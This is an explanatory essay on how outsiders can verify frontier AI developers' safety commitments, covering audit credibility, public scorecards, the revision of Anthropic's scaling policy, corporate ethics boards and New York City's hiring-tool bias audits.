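# Verifying AI Developers' Safety Commitments: Cost, Credibility and the Limits of Intrusive Audits

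## What is being verified, and what makes a check credible?

Verifying an AI developer's safety commitments means gathering evidence that lets someone else judge whether the developer kept them. These commitments come from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Partly by choice and partly under law, these companies have committed to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, add safeguards, and hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. Most of the evidence on whether they do so is in their own records.

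The present discussion largely began when Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, asked how AI companies could move beyond ethics principles to claims that outsiders can check. They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They deliberately set a looser standard than proof, because few claims about a company's conduct will ever be certain. Their examples range from the fairly definite (the cloud services that run our systems are secure) to the very broad (we will act in line with society's interests), and they thought many real claims were too vague to assess on public information. They wanted confidence in a developer to be proportional to the evidence, which would rule out both blind trust and blind rejection.

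### The promises

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, held in the online AI policy archive AGORA, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the terms in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find dangerous behaviour), protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and report publicly on what major new models can and cannot do.

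The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024, when sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the signatories to setting thresholds above which a risk is intolerable. In the extreme case, they will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be transparent to the public about how they do this, except where details would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information.

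A safety framework is a company's own policy on which risks it measures and what it will do at each level of risk. The first appeared in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that tests frontier models, counted twelve by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. All twelve provided for their own revision, so the standard for an audit can change from one year to the next.

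### Four kinds of claim

Some safety claims are about a model. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. When OpenAI reports that a new model falls below that threshold, the obvious evidence is a test that an outsider with suitable access can repeat. The tester still has to establish that the model tested is the one in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a relaxed filter, a new tool or different standing instructions can change how the same underlying model behaves. A test done with little effort can also understate what a model can do.

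Other claims concern a training run, the long computation that produces a model. A developer might state how much computing power a run used, or that it stopped a run that was approaching a risk threshold. Questioning the finished model helps little, since its answers do not reveal how many chips the run used or for how long. An outsider needs logs, a hardware inventory and an account of how the company divided the hardware between projects. Such records can also expose a large run that the company never announced. Gaps in the account may reflect poor bookkeeping or an attempt to mislead the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues (2026) treat either as informative.

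Claims about procedures concern what people did, in what order and on whose authority. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute the access they had agreed. The institute was the other party to that promise, so it could tell whether it had received access. When a procedure is purely internal, no outside party can confirm it in this way. To learn whether a safety team's warning reached the executive who approved a release, a reviewer has to read decision records and escalation logs and then ask staff how decisions are made in practice.

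Security claims concern who could steal or tamper with the system. The White House signatories promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. A reviewer can compare access lists with job descriptions and hire specialists to attempt a break-in. Testing the public product is a poor substitute, since a company may defend that product well but leave the servers that store its weights comparatively exposed. Security evidence is also the hardest to publish, because a detailed account of a weakness would help a thief.

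Most real promises combine more than one kind of claim. The Seoul pledge to withhold a model whose risks exceed a threshold includes a claim about the model (its measured ability), one about procedure (somebody with authority looked at the measurement before release) and one about security (nobody can take the weights and run them without the safeguards). Engineers in aviation and nuclear power split such claims into subclaims and attach an argument and evidence to each, and Brundage and colleagues recommended doing the same for AI in 2020. Without this step, an auditor can draw a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about the part he examined. The 2026 paper calls this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might clear a company after examining its flagship product, while the company runs a riskier model internally.

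### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are automated. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes an automated evaluation as a repeatable test that scores each answer without direct human judgement, often by using another language model. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. An auditor may run new evaluations or repeat the developer's own, but the results are only part of the evidence.

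A model's capabilities alone do not show whether its developer kept its safety commitments. If an evaluator finds that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, the developer has not necessarily broken a promise, because its framework may permit release once certain safeguards are in place. A company that skipped every step it promised can also release a harmless model. To check compliance, the auditor asks whether the company ran the test when it said it would, whether the result reached the people who decide, and whether the required safeguards were working on release day. Evaluations such as public benchmark scores also do not always measure risk, according to attendees at a discussion summarised by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

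*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "compliance review", which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an "adequacy review", which checks whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, would contain the risk. A company can comply fully with a weak framework. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include leading developers, accepts that third parties can confirm both evaluations and safety claims, but only "in appropriate contexts", and its members would have a large say in deciding which contexts are appropriate.

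### How much a clean report is worth

A check is credible to the extent that a clean report should raise a sceptic's confidence that the developer complied. This depends on how much more likely firms that comply are to pass than firms that do not. If nearly every firm passes, a pass is weak evidence, however much work went into the check.

Suppose a sceptic expects 800 of 1,000 hypothetical firms to comply and 200 not to. If compliant firms pass a check 95% of the time and non-compliant firms pass 90% of the time, 760 compliant and 180 non-compliant firms will pass. About 81% of the firms that pass are then compliant, so a clean report raises the sceptic's confidence in a firm by only about one percentage point, from 80%. If non-compliant firms instead pass only 20% of the time, 40 of them pass, and 95% of the firms with clean reports are compliant.

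If a sceptic starts with confidence *p* that a firm complies, and compliant firms pass at rate *a* and non-compliant firms at rate *b*, then the sceptic's confidence after a pass is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. The table applies this to two sceptics, with *a* fixed at 95%. All its figures are illustrative.

| Starting confidence | Non-compliant firms that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
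|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 80% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 83% | 6% |

The right-hand column matters to developers too. The first sceptic would still think a firm that failed the lax check was more likely than not to be compliant, so the firm could dismiss the failure as weak evidence. Homewood and colleagues call it a false positive when a reviewer clears a company that has broken its framework, and a false negative when a reviewer condemns one that has kept it, which brings the company undeserved bad publicity.

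A sceptic will seldom know a check's pass rates, because measuring how often non-compliant developers pass requires knowing independently which developers are non-compliant. In practice, people have to judge a check by its design and ask what would stop an offender from passing.

### Five conditions of a credible check

A credible check needs a clear standard, enough access, an independent checker, a right to publish and a consequence for failure.

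A reviewer needs a clear standard to fail a company. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as "speculative" and subject to refinement. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, a clause that no conduct could breach. Homewood and colleagues would replace such clauses with if-then commitments that name the condition and the response. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends the looseness of the early frameworks. He compares them to a first product release, which a company puts out early and then improves, and he doubts that anyone could have written rigorous standards for systems that did not yet exist. He is probably right about that, but a reviewer who must read every doubtful clause generously will still pass most offenders. Karnofsky offers outsiders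 something firmer to examine in the meantime, namely how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and then settle the open questions.

A reviewer's access determines which kinds of non-compliance they could notice. An organisation chart shows how a company intends to govern itself, but a careless company can draw the same chart as a careful one. Internal reports, interviews and technical systems are harder to fake, though Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or stand to gain from a launch. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale that grades how much confidence an audit can support. The higher levels require deeper access.

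Independence guards against a checker who would rather not find problems. At a Stanford HAI workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence described the usual practice as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (*Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). Hiring an outside auditor only partly helps, because auditors want to keep large clients, and a small firm with one big customer may feel this pressure most. But auditors also have a reason to protect their reputations, since a clean report from an auditor nobody trusts is worth little to the client.

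The right to publish matters because a developer that can withhold reports can also choose among them. Under the stricter check, a non-compliant firm passes 20% of the time. If each firm commissions two reviews and releases only a favourable one, and the reviewers err independently, a non-compliant firm has a 36% chance of obtaining at least one clean report. The sceptic's confidence on seeing a clean report then falls from 95% to about 92%, or to about 86% if each firm commissions five reviews. Homewood and colleagues list levels of disclosure ranging from none, through a bare acknowledgement that a review occurred, to a detailed report with follow-up actions. A bare acknowledgement provides almost no evidence of compliance, because a company that failed the review could truthfully issue one too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED),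 makes maximum transparency the default and calls for evaluators to disclose enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits.

Unlike the other conditions, the consequence for failure acts mainly on the company's behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees improved their performance when they expected an audit. If failure also delays a release or brings a penalty, more firms should comply in the first place, and the sceptic can reasonably start from a higher figure than 80%. The Seoul text specifies no penalty for a signatory that breaks its commitments. The mildest response that Homewood and colleagues consider is to delay nothing, whatever the reviewer finds. However, heavier consequences also give a company more to gain from deceiving the reviewer, so they may make clean reports less trustworthy when the reviewer has poor access.

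### Cost and intrusiveness

The cost of a check is the money and working time it uses. Its intrusiveness is how much it demands of the developer in access, staff time, delay and exposure of confidential information. Staff time belongs to both. Money, staff time, delay and exposure of confidential information need to be counted separately, because a single total would obscure this overlap and the fact that these burdens fall on different people and have different remedies.

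Money is the simplest thing a review requires. Reviewers' fees rise with the hours they work, and some costs stay the same however narrow the review, which is hard on smaller companies. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues noted that someone must pay, whether the audited firm, the industry or taxpayers, but did not say who should. Staff time is harder to buy. Managers negotiate the terms, lawyers supervise which documents leave the company, and engineers sit for interviews. The people best able to answer a reviewer's questions are probably the ones doing the safety work, and even with a larger budget a company can't quickly hire more of them.

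How much a review delays a developer depends more on its timing than on the effort involved. An annual review can run alongside ordinary work without delaying anything, but a much smaller one can delay a release by days or weeks if the release has to wait for it. Rivals who face no such review gain that time, and customers lose it. Unlike an excessive fee, which can be refunded, a leak of secrets such as model weights is irreversible, and it may harm people who had no part in the audit.

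Reducing one of these quantities can also increase another. A company can confine reviewers to a supervised reading room and log every file they open, which lowers the risk of a leak but raises both the fees and the hours its own staff spend. Giving reviewers copies of everything is quick and cheap unless some of the material leaks. When a developer objects that an audit would cost too much, it may mean any of the four, and a public subsidy for the auditor's fees would not help a developer that is mainly worried about losing its weights.

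## What can outsiders learn from public documents?

The least burdensome way to check a developer is to compare what it publishes with what it promised. Outsiders can do this without permission, and it takes none of the developer's time and exposes none of its secrets. Of the five conditions of a credible check, this method scores well on independence and the right to publish, but badly on access.

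### Scoring the White House commitments

The fullest study of this kind, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all sixteen signatories on the eight commitments they made. The signatories were the original seven companies from July 2023, eight that joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The study counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

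The White House text did not specify what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to staff who need it. A company scored one point if the search found documents sufficient to show it had met the indicator, and zero otherwise.

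Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two initially agreed on 363 pairs, or 76%. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, but two people who awarded points at random to about half the pairs would agree about half the time. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to "protect children", and it is hard to say what would fulfill that promise.

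The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score is not evidence that signing changed what a company does.

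Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score was 17% according to the paper's abstract but 23% according to its table of results, because Palantir scores zero on this commitment in the text and full marks in the table. Either way, most signatories had published nothing that earned a point. The next lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Eight companies scored zero on it, which is odd, since a company that pays for such reports has good reason to publicize that. Companies averaged 35% on red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks the White House had listed.

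Some of the high scores are generous. The average for watermarking and similar labels on AI-made images and audio was 92%, but companies that don't make image or audio models received these points automatically. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

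### What a low score means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Wang and colleagues stress that a company may have kept a promise without publishing anything about it, because only the sixth of the eight commitments required signatories to report publicly. Companies also have a legitimate reason to say little about how they guard their model weights.

A zero should therefore worry a sceptic more if companies that comply usually publish. If one in five companies with an insider-threat programme described it publicly, and no company without one claimed to have it, a sceptic who was 50% confident that a company had a programme and found no description should lower his confidence only to about 44%. If the company had promised to publish the description, however, its absence would itself be a breach.

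The researchers do not accept secrecy as a complete excuse. For each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so they conclude that the other companies could probably disclose more without weakening their defences.

They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They would also tailor commitments to what each company does, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that trains few models to guard its weights. They suggest that signatories report what they have done about each promise after, say, six months. Reporting would take little effort, and outsiders could learn much more from a company's failure to mention a promise. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, although this is the company's own account.

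### Two broader indices

Two recurring indices cover more than one set of promises. One of them, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about the data and computing power behind their main model, the model itself, and its use after release. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (Exame, 2026), a Brazilian news report on the index, notes that a company can have a good model and a poor score, or the reverse.

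The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers companies' conduct. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, though not every expert graded every area.

| | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
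|---|---|---|---|
| What the scores measure | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Disclosure about data, computing power, models and their use | Safety practices, as experts judge them |
| Companies | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Date | Evidence to December 2024 | December 2025 | Evidence to June 2026 |
| Results | Average 53%; highest OpenAI (83%), lowest Apple (13%) | Average 41 out of 100; highest IBM (95), lowest xAI and Midjourney (14 each) | Highest Anthropic (C+); xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |
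| Use of companies' own answers | None beyond published documents | Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index | Five companies answered a survey |

In the safety index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. All nine companies received their lowest or joint-lowest grade, never above a D+, in what the institute calls existential safety, which concerns their plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

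A company can rank very differently from one study to another. IBM has the highest score in the history of the transparency index, but Wang and colleagues gave it 53% overall and zero for both red-teaming and weight security. OpenAI led their table but was in the transparency index's middle group of seven companies, which averaged 36. A buyer would learn a good deal from IBM's score of 95 about what data went into a model, but much less about whether IBM tests its models for help with biological weapons.

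The studies also differ in how much they depend on the companies' cooperation. Seven companies, including IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on themselves for the transparency index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute largely to effort. Part of a company's score therefore reflects its willingness to take part.

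Asking companies to take part produces information. When the index team first requested such reports, in 2024, companies disclosed new facts on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. The average fell to 41 in 2025, but this change is harder to interpret because the team changed the indicators and added companies. Some of the decline certainly reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The work costs developers little, but it is slow. The 2025 edition took the team a year, and although AI agents helped find documents, people still had to review everything the agents found.

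Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's 35 questions for the safety index. Answering was one of the 37 indicators, and so was endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for reasons unrelated to a broken promise. The experts also chose their own weights within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot trace how a given fact affected a grade. Wang and colleagues published a justification for every point they gave or withheld, so a company can dispute a specific scoring decision.

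One clear advantage of the safety index is that it draws on journalism and other outside reports. Meta's written policy for protecting whistleblowers is reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. Wang and her colleagues would have had to ignore that evidence under their rules, and a study that read only Meta's own documents would probably have missed it.

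### Missing reports and unseen tests

Public documents are good evidence that a company has not published something it promised. At the White House, companies promised public reports that would include the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming. When Amazon released its Nova models in December 2024, its technical report mentioned red-teaming by people and automated tools, inside and outside the company, but did not give the results. Wang and colleagues therefore withheld the point for reporting on adversarial testing, and anyone can confirm the omission by reading the report.

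Amazon received a point for reporting its safety evaluations because it wrote in the same technical report that it had tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The point relies on Amazon's own statement, which does not show whether the testing was thorough or had any bearing on the release. The scorers also appear inconsistent. They recorded no evidence of outside red-teaming at Amazon, but in their note on the company's adversarial testing they mentioned that Amazon had reported such red-teaming.

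Other points rest on equally thin evidence. Anthropic earned one for the security of its weights partly because it wrote that it was implementing a rule requiring two people to approve access. It earned another because its policy indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. Both statements may well be true, and companies risk embarrassment by publishing falsehoods. But a company that wrote the policy and neglected the programme would have earned the same two points.

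Outsiders could learn more if companies published more detail, which they rarely do at present. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations of their main models but often leave out the methods and details an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. In a test of safe behaviour, undisclosed overlap could make a model look more reliable than it is.

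The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it, too, cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also does not grade companies' spending on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Wang and her colleagues found the least evidence in this same area, so readers can learn little from two of the main public scorecards about whether a thief could steal a frontier model.

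A company's statements are more persuasive when they count against it. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used a model widely before outside testing was finished, and a developer has little reason to invent that. The order matters if the model was risky enough to need outside testing at all. None of the other eight companies disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use.

When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, its release materials described no pre-release safety testing. Readers cannot tell from them whether DeepSeek did no such testing or chose not to describe it. Outsiders can download the model's public weights and test it themselves, but their results will not show what DeepSeek knew when it released the model.

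A developer's silence doesn't prove that it broke a promise. DeepSeek signed neither the White House commitments nor the original Seoul commitments, and by June 2026 it had published no safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it an F for both risk assessment and safety frameworks. Those grades seem fair as a judgement of how much reassurance DeepSeek offers the public, but someone reviewing its compliance would have almost nothing to review. A company that promises little may therefore escape the specific criticism directed at one that promises more and falls short. Laws such as California's SB 53 reduce this advantage where they apply, because they require companies to publish some information.

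### When the promise changes first

A commitment can also change between the day a company makes it and the day someone checks it. In July 2023 the White House commitments covered models more powerful than anything then on the market. When more companies signed in September, the text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, which extended the promises to companies behind the frontier. Most of the later changes to companies' own policies that have drawn attention narrowed their commitments.

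The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new terms Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports that Anthropic publishes.

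Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses influence over how the technology develops. Its later position is consistent with this. According to the Future of Life Institute, in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and on terms that others could verify.

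The institute's reviewers were unpersuaded and urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat, which one of them wrote "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". They objected that if every developer may relax its safeguards when its rivals do, each can cite the others, and standards fall everywhere. They found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute added that the companies' calls for a joint pause do not define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

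Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would do little good, but it had competitors when it made the original pledge, and the pledge was valuable mainly because it would apply when stopping would hurt the company. A sceptic can accept Anthropic's argument and still trust the next unconditional promise less, whether it comes from Anthropic or anyone else. The reviewers still gave Anthropic their highest grade for a safety framework, a B-, and credited it with providing for outside reviews of its risk reports and of whether it follows its own procedures.

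Anyone with both versions can detect a change like this one by comparing them, but reading documents works less well for judging compliance. A reviewer who checks Anthropic against version 3.0 could truthfully report full compliance even if the company had done something version 2 forbade. Reviewers therefore need to report any weakening of the text alongside the result. They also need to keep their own dated copies, since Wang and colleagues found that companies often take documents down or bury them several layers deep on their websites.

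The new condition is also harder to check than the old pledge. Under the earlier policy, outsiders needed to know whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate and whether the company had paused. Now they must also know whether it has a significant lead, which depends on its competitors' unreleased models.

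## Why do ethics boards and box-ticking audits fail?

A company can appoint an ethics board or hire an auditor, and show these selected outsiders more than it publishes. Some of the best-documented attempts involve makers of police equipment and hiring software, and most produced little evidence that should persuade a sceptic. In nearly all of them, the company controlled something the check depended on, such as who sat on the board, which product the auditor examined or whether anyone saw the result.

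### Three boards

*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Google said the council would consider some of the hardest questions arising under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council's eight members, among them a philosopher, a privacy researcher and a former diplomat, were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The announcement gave them no power over any product and did not specify what internal information they would see.

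Within a week, one member had declined his place and Google's staff had petitioned against another, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) reported on the employees' open letter, which objected to a conservative think tank head's views on transgender people and immigrants. Google closed the council on 4 April. It had never met, according to AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019).

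The council never reviewed anything, so its collapse doesn't show what advice it would have given. It most plainly lacked independence, since Google chose its members and topics and could dissolve it with a note at the top of a blog post. Had it survived, it would also have had no clear standard to apply and no way to penalize Google for ignoring its advice.

The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted three years and achieved more. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, report that it met officially twice a year and that Axon paid each member $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting attended. Its members saw products at the planning stage, and the board published annual reports. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with helping to keep facial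 recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. One of the nine was Miles Brundage, who had led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims.

Axon's ethics board could only advise the company. In spring 2022, after studying Taser-armed drones for more than a year, the board voted 8–4 against even a small pilot in which police would have used them only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by surveillance cameras. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), and Axon had broken its commitment to consult the board first. Nine members resigned four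 days after the announcement. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that Axon halted the plan.

Axon's board had reasonable access and could publish, but no contract penalized Axon for skipping the consultation. The resignations did hurt the company, and they probably contributed to the halt, but members can resign only once, and the company then loses the advisers most willing to object. Later that year Axon set up a new council, which comments on a limited number of its products.

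OpenAI's board of directors had formal power that Axon's ethics board lacked, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. It governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and owed its duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public no examples. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

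The directors may also have lacked access to accurate information about safety. Helen Toner, one of the three, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the directors could not know how well these worked. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that a law firm's review had found the previous board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

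Whatever the directors knew, they published too little to persuade the staff and investors whose support they needed. Those groups had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. A board that can dismiss a chief executive therefore still depends on people who can leave and take the company's value with them. It is more likely to keep their support if it can show them its evidence.

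### An audit of one use case

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and online games. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the author Cathy O'Neil, to audit the software for bias, and released the report in January 2021. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. In the use that ORCAA examined, the software ranked the applicants. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and human reviewers considered the rest.

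ORCAA asked HireVue's teams, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants how the software might fail them. It then worked out a list of remedies with the company. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

The audit led to at least one improvement. HireVue's software left about 5% of videos to human reviewers because those videos had too little content for it to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority applicants more often gave very short answers. HireVue began scoring those answers by software as well, which closed the gap.

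ORCAA acknowledged that its work was "not a comprehensive audit", and it left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds for individual clients. It checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but a match does not show that high scorers do the job better. It accepted, without checking, HireVue's assurances about data security and about which remedies the company had carried out.

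The dispute was mostly about how HireVue used the report. ORCAA had encouraged the company to choose a difficult case and warned that the one it chose was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. HireVue still called the case "a representative use case" in a statement quoted in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021). HireVue's announcement, *Industry leadership*, presented the audit alongside the company's decision to stop analysing applicants' faces, although ORCAA recorded that this change had begun before the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a firm that monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup that HireVue was damaging the whole field by turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing material.

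Readers had no agreed standard for judging whether the audit's scope was adequate. ORCAA's own chief strategist, Jacob Appel, said in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that an algorithm audit was whatever the chosen auditor offered. Ryan Carrier was harsher in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), where he called reports such as HireVue's "a consulting gig". Carrier has an interest in certified audits, since his organisation, ForHumanity, launched a certification course for AI auditors. But his complaint fits this case, because HireVue could publish an honest report on one product and leave customers to assume that it applied to the others.

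### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that they use the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

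The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

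To see how many employers had complied, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students examined 391 employers drawn at random from a list made up mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, searching its website and its pages on two job sites, and recorded anything that might be an audit or a notice. The researchers then checked these finds and contacted the employers, which turned up two audits the students had missed.

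The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other 373 employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule them. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one of them need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the score, which outsiders cannot see. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance",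 meaning that the public cannot tell compliance from non-compliance.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assessed the quality of the audits employers did publish, finding 116 in 44 reports over more than a year. Some had little to do with the tool in use. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. The law also lets an employer pool its records with those of others using the same tool, so it can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

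Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *n* members of a group are known to have applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate could range from *s* / (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

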